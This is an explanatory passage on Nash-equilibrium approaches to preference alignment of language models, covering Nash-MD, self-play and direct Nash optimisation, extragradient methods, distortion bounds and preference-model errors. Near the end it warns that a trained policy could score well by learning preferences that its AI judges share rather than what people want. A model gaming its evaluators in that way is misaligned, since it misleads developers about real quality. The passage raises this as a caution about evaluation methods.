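### How much depends on the payoff

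Shi and colleagues then asked which of these properties still hold if the payoff is some other function of the choice probability. The game selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists if the payoff for winning a majority is at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for losing one is lower than for a tie. For continuous payoffs, staying within the Smith set also requires that one player's gain relative to a tie always equals the other's loss. The log-odds of a choice satisfy both conditions. Under Bradley–Terry they are differences between scores, so the game with this payoff includes ordinary reward training as a special case. A payoff that depends only on which answer has the majority also works, although it is not continuous.

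These payoffs do not lead to the same policy, as the example of a, b and c shows.

| Payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice probability | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Log-odds | 24.6% | 11.8% | 63.7% |
| Majority only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

How often a Nash policy gives each answer in a cycle therefore depends partly on a technical choice by the developer.

A developer who wants the policy to reflect how raters split cannot rely on a Nash policy. With two answers and no KL penalty, a Nash policy always gives the answer that 60 per cent of raters prefer. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff cannot fix this in general, because no smooth, learnable payoff guarantees a unique Nash policy that matches the raters' split, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

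### The game with a KL penalty

In practice developers want the policy to stay near a starting policy π₀, so Munos and colleagues subtract the usual KL penalty from each player's payoff. They prove that the resulting game has exactly one Nash policy, which satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y over π)/τ) / Z

where P(y over π) is the probability that raters prefer y to an answer drawn from π. This is the formula for reward training with a win rate in place of the reward. Since the win rate depends on π, the policy appears on both sides, and finding it takes repeated updates.

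If the starting policy gives a, b and c equally often and τ is 0.1, the Nash policy gives them 43, 15 and 42 per cent of the time. If τ is 0.01, it gives them 31, 13 and 56 per cent of the time, close to the figures without a penalty.

A Condorcet winner also no longer gets nearly all of the probability. In the blue-sky example, answer B beats both alternatives. With τ at 0.25, reward training gave B 95 per cent of the time, but the Nash policy gives it only 41 per cent. A score gap of 1 becomes a lead of only 23 percentage points in choice probability, so the same τ restrains the policy about four times as strongly. Comparing the two methods at equal τ would therefore be misleading.

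The two objectives can favour different policies even when Bradley–Terry describes raters perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with a poor, a good and an excellent answer, scored 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Under either objective, an unconstrained policy should always give the excellent answer. But suppose the policy must give the poor answer twice as often as the excellent one, as might happen if a model's attempts at the excellent answer succeed one time in three. Always attempting the excellent answer then gives an expected reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the good answer, but raters prefer the good answer to the result of the attempt in 50 of 99 comparisons.

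That majority is tiny, but it grows when the gaps between scores are larger. With scores of 2.2 for good and 6.9 for excellent, the attempt still has the higher expected reward, 2.3 against 2.2, but raters prefer the good answer 60 per cent of the time. The two objectives disagree because expected reward keeps rising with the size of a gap, even after the choice probability has levelled off near 100 per cent. Which objective is better depends on whether a large gap means a large benefit or only that raters choose consistently.

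### Nash-MD

When preferences form a cycle, training each new policy to beat the last one never settles on a Nash policy. The best reply to a policy that always answers a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a again. Older methods, such as fictitious play, solve this by playing against a mixture of all past policies, but keeping and running every past version of a language model would take a lot of storage and compute.

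Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard method for optimising probability distributions. It needs only the current policy πₜ and the starting policy. With a learning rate η, each update has three steps:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the two policies, with probabilities proportional to πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. For each answer, find the probability that raters prefer it to an answer from this opponent.
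3. Multiply the opponent's probability of giving each answer by exp(η · win rate), and rescale the results to add up to one. This is the new policy.

In the example, with equal starting probabilities, a has a win rate of 60 per cent, c 47 and b 43, so the first update favours a. As a becomes more common, the win rate of c rises, and later updates favour c.

The convergence proof tracks the KL distance D from the Nash policy to the current one, and shows that

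D(t+1) ≤ (1 − ητ) · D(t) + 2η²

Mixing in the starting policy shrinks the distance by the factor 1 − ητ. The Nash policy never loses to the opponent in the penalised game, so the win rates do not move the policy away from it, apart from an overshoot of at most 2η². If η decreases at the right rate, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the final policy, so earlier policies need not be averaged. The bound is loose. With τ at 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 exact updates.

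A language model has too many possible answers to compute the updates exactly, so the current policy writes one answer, the opponent writes another, and a preference model estimates the probability that raters prefer the first. Training subtracts one half and the KL penalty from that probability and uses the result as the reward for the first answer. The opponent picks each word by blending the two networks' predictions. This only approximates the mixture in the first step.

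Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They varied the starting policy's weight in the opponent from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always playing against the starting policy). The table shows how often the judge preferred each policy to one trained on a scalar reward.

| Weight of starting policy in opponent | Win rate against reward-trained policy |
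|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

A small weight worked best, although fluctuations in the results between 0.125 and 0.5 suggest considerable noise. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding that Nash training is better than reward training, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality and they did not tune the methods carefully. The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others in the experiment, so the judge's preferences between these policies had a Condorcet winner, and a single score could have identified the best one.

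### Self-play and its successors

Most later methods use a similar update, which in logarithms is

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ητ) · log πₜ(y) + ητ · log π₀(y) + η · P(y over opponent) + constant

The methods differ mainly in which opponent they use and whether they include the pull towards π₀. In each round, every answer still has a single score, its win rate against the opponent. Unlike a fixed reward, this score changes as the policies change, so these methods can follow a cycle.

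Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced **self-play preference optimisation** in 2024. It trains the current policy against itself and sets τ to zero. The policy can circle the equilibrium indefinitely, so only the average of all the policies produced during training is guaranteed to approach it. Yue Wu and colleagues developed a version for language models the same year.

**Direct Nash optimisation** also uses win rates against the current policy, but Rosset and colleagues designed it to be as simple to run as direct preference optimisation. In each round, the policy generates a large batch of answers, a judge compares them, and the policy is trained on the results as if they were a fixed data set. In the theoretical version, the policy's log-probabilities are trained to match the win rates, and the average policy converges to the Nash equilibrium. The practical version departs from this by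 using GPT-4 as the judge, including GPT-4's own answers in the comparisons, and training only on pairs with a large difference in quality.

The model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, rose from 7 to 33 per cent, which was impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters in 2024. But the model learned from a stronger teacher whose judgments and answers it could imitate, so the gain does not show that seeking an equilibrium helped.

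***Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)***, by Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), adds a look-ahead. It first makes a trial update against the current policy, then makes the real update from the same starting point, using the trial policy as the opponent. In the example, the trial update makes a more common, so c already does better against the opponent used in the real update.

The table summarises the guarantees that Zhou and colleagues compare. The last column is for the game without a KL penalty and omits constants and logarithms. In that column, ε is the remaining gap from equilibrium.

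| Method | Opponent | What converges | Updates needed without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimisation | Current policy | Average policy | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | Current policy mixed with starting policy | Final policy | No result given |
| Extragradient preference optimisation | Trial policy | Final policy | 1/ε |

With the penalty, the distance from equilibrium after T updates falls roughly as 1/T under Nash-MD and as (1 − ητ)^T under the extragradient method. If ητ is 0.01, (1 − ητ)^T falls to about 1/23,000 after 1,000 updates. Random errors in the estimated win rates do not slow convergence, but they leave a final error that grows with their variance. These results apply to a policy whose answer probabilities can be adjusted independently, which a neural network only approximates.

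Zhou and colleagues also avoid a practical weakness of earlier methods, which define each update as the solution to a separate optimisation problem. Developers can take only a few steps towards each solution in practice, so errors accumulate. The extragradient update needs just one gradient step at a time. When Zhou and colleagues trained language models for equal numbers of passes through the data, their method had better win rates than the alternatives in head-to-head comparisons, as judged by the same preference function that defined the game. This is the right test of how well an algorithm finds an equilibrium, but it doesn't measure whether people would like the answers.

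Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between images, and report better results than earlier preference-based methods. The generator plays against its previous version while staying near the original. In theory, each image should be scored by its win rate against the previous version's images. Estimating that rate would take many comparisons, so they train on single pairs of preferred and rejected images with a logistic loss. The loss is close to that of direct preference optimisation, except that it measures change from a blend of the original and previous generators. Part of the improvement could therefore come from using fresh images in each round.

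### What users gain on average

A win rate measures how many people prefer an answer, but not how much they benefit from it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit can be lost as a result. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The distortion of a training method is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

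For a Nash policy, with or without a limit on KL distance, the distortion is at most

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The proof replaces the logistic curve with a linear bound. For any two values between 0 and 1,

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ β · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Because the right-hand side is linear, the inequality still holds after averaging over people and answers. When x is drawn from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average value, the left-hand side is not negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The best average value is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which is the bound above.

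If people choose their least valued answer over their most valued answer 1 per cent of the time, β is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so the Nash policy achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible average value.

No method can guarantee a better result from one comparison per person. Suppose about 10 per cent of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. With β at 4.6, every comparison splits almost evenly. The average value of a is more than twice that of any other answer, but the comparisons provide almost no information about which answer has the highest average.

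Reward training has weaker guarantees. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion without a KL limit is at most the square of the Nash figure, or 5.5 when β is 4.6. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example like theirs, suppose 96 per cent of people value a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4 per cent value b at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons set a or b against c. With β at 4.6, b beats c 4.9 per cent of the time and a beats c 4.6 per cent of the time, so Bradley–Terry scores b above a. If the starting policy almost never gives c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and reward training picks b over a, even though the average value of b is 0.04 and that of a is 0.21. In a direct comparison, people would choose a over b 70 per cent of the time, and a Nash policy would follow that majority.

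The example requires the compared answers to come from a very different source than the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the answers come from the starting policy itself, as is common in practice.

### Minorities with strong preferences

The distortion bound relies on people choosing less consistently when they care less. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants that shows how much this matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, information about grants is worth 1 to the poorer 20 per cent of users, and leaving it out is worth 0.1 to everyone else. If people always choose what they prefer, the Nash policy follows the majority and leaves the information out. If choices follow the logistic formula with β at 4.6, the poorer users choose the information 99 per cent of the time, while the others reject it only 61 per cent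 of the time. The information then wins 51 per cent of comparisons, and the Nash policy includes it.

Real raters may behave more like the first case, since someone who finds a paragraph slightly annoying can reject it every time. As β grows, choices become more consistent and the bound rises without limit.

A policy that does well on average can also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and held out some of the ratings to measure satisfaction. For each of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children, they measured a policy's distortion by comparing it with the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group. On average, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28 under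 a single Nash policy, compared with a better 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random. The Nash policy raised satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups.

Their remedy keeps a separate mixture for each group and gives each person a blend of the mixtures for the groups they belong to. After every comparison, the algorithm updates the mixtures and their weights for that person's groups. With enough data, the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues then holds for every group at once, and distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite that the KL limit allows. On the coffee data, the algorithm reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08.

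Brodkey and colleagues repeated the study with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing people of different ages, education and tastes. The figures were 1.07 for the group-based policy, 1.36 for a single Nash policy and 1.74 for random answers, some of which were wrong. The method works only if the developer knows which groups matter and which of them each user belongs to. The researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at part of the data, so the benefit could be smaller for groups chosen without looking at the data.

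### Random answers to the same question

Someone who asks a Nash policy the same question twice may get different answers. Language models already vary their wording, but a Nash policy could also vary the substance, such as the medical advice it gives.

Munos and colleagues regard the mixture as an advantage when people disagree. They describe three types of people, each indifferent between most answers but with one firm preference, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, reward training settles on one answer, and a small shift in these shares can make it switch completely to another. The Nash policy gives the three answers 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time, and these figures change only gradually as the population changes. The Nash policy is stable in this way only when preferences form a cycle. With two answers and no KL penalty,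 a shift in support from 51 to 49 per cent reverses it completely.

The guarantee of winning half the time also applies only before the policy draws its answer. In the example of a, b and c, suppose each user saw the answer and then compared it with its strongest rival. A policy that always answers a would lose 60 per cent of these comparisons. The Nash policy would lose 70 per cent, because it often gives c, which loses to b 70 per cent of the time, and sometimes gives b, which loses to a 90 per cent of the time. A developer who wants one fixed answer could therefore reasonably choose a, which loses to its strongest rival less often than b or c does.

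How often this problem would arise depends on how common cycles are. If most prompts have a Condorcet winner, the variety in a Nash policy's answers will come mainly from the KL penalty, as it does in reward training.

### Errors in the preference model

A Nash policy is an equilibrium of the preference model's choices, which may differ from raters' choices. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is less sensitive than a reward model to which answers appear in the training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a preference model learns the true choice probability for each pair, regardless of how often that pair appears. A reward model's scores, by contrast, shift with the choice of pairs unless Bradley–Terry holds. Developers could therefore keep a preference model and add to it as the policy changes, instead of fitting the scores again. With limited data, though,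 the preference model will be least accurate on the kinds of answer that are rare in its training data.

A Nash policy finds the Condorcet winner as long as the model predicts every majority correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. This follows from Shi and colleagues' result on payoffs. But a position bias can make the model predict the wrong majority. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer x to y, and the model adds 10 percentage points to whichever answer comes first. It then predicts a majority for x when x comes first and a majority for y when y comes first. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues trained, do not guarantee consistent predictions when the answers swap places.

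An error is worse when the model wrongly predicts that one strange answer beats all others. That answer becomes a Condorcet winner in the game, and without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives it. The policy therefore still needs to stay near a trusted starting policy, even when the model scores pairs.

AI judges make such errors difficult to detect. PaLM 2 judged the summaries in the Nash-MD experiment. GPT-4 supplied the training judgments for direct Nash optimisation, and a GPT-4 model decides the comparisons on AlpacaEval, so a policy could score well by learning preferences that the two judges share. Beating a few fixed opponents is also a weak test of an equilibrium, since a Nash policy should win at least half of its comparisons with any rival. A stronger test would train new policies to beat the finished one and ask people to judge the results.
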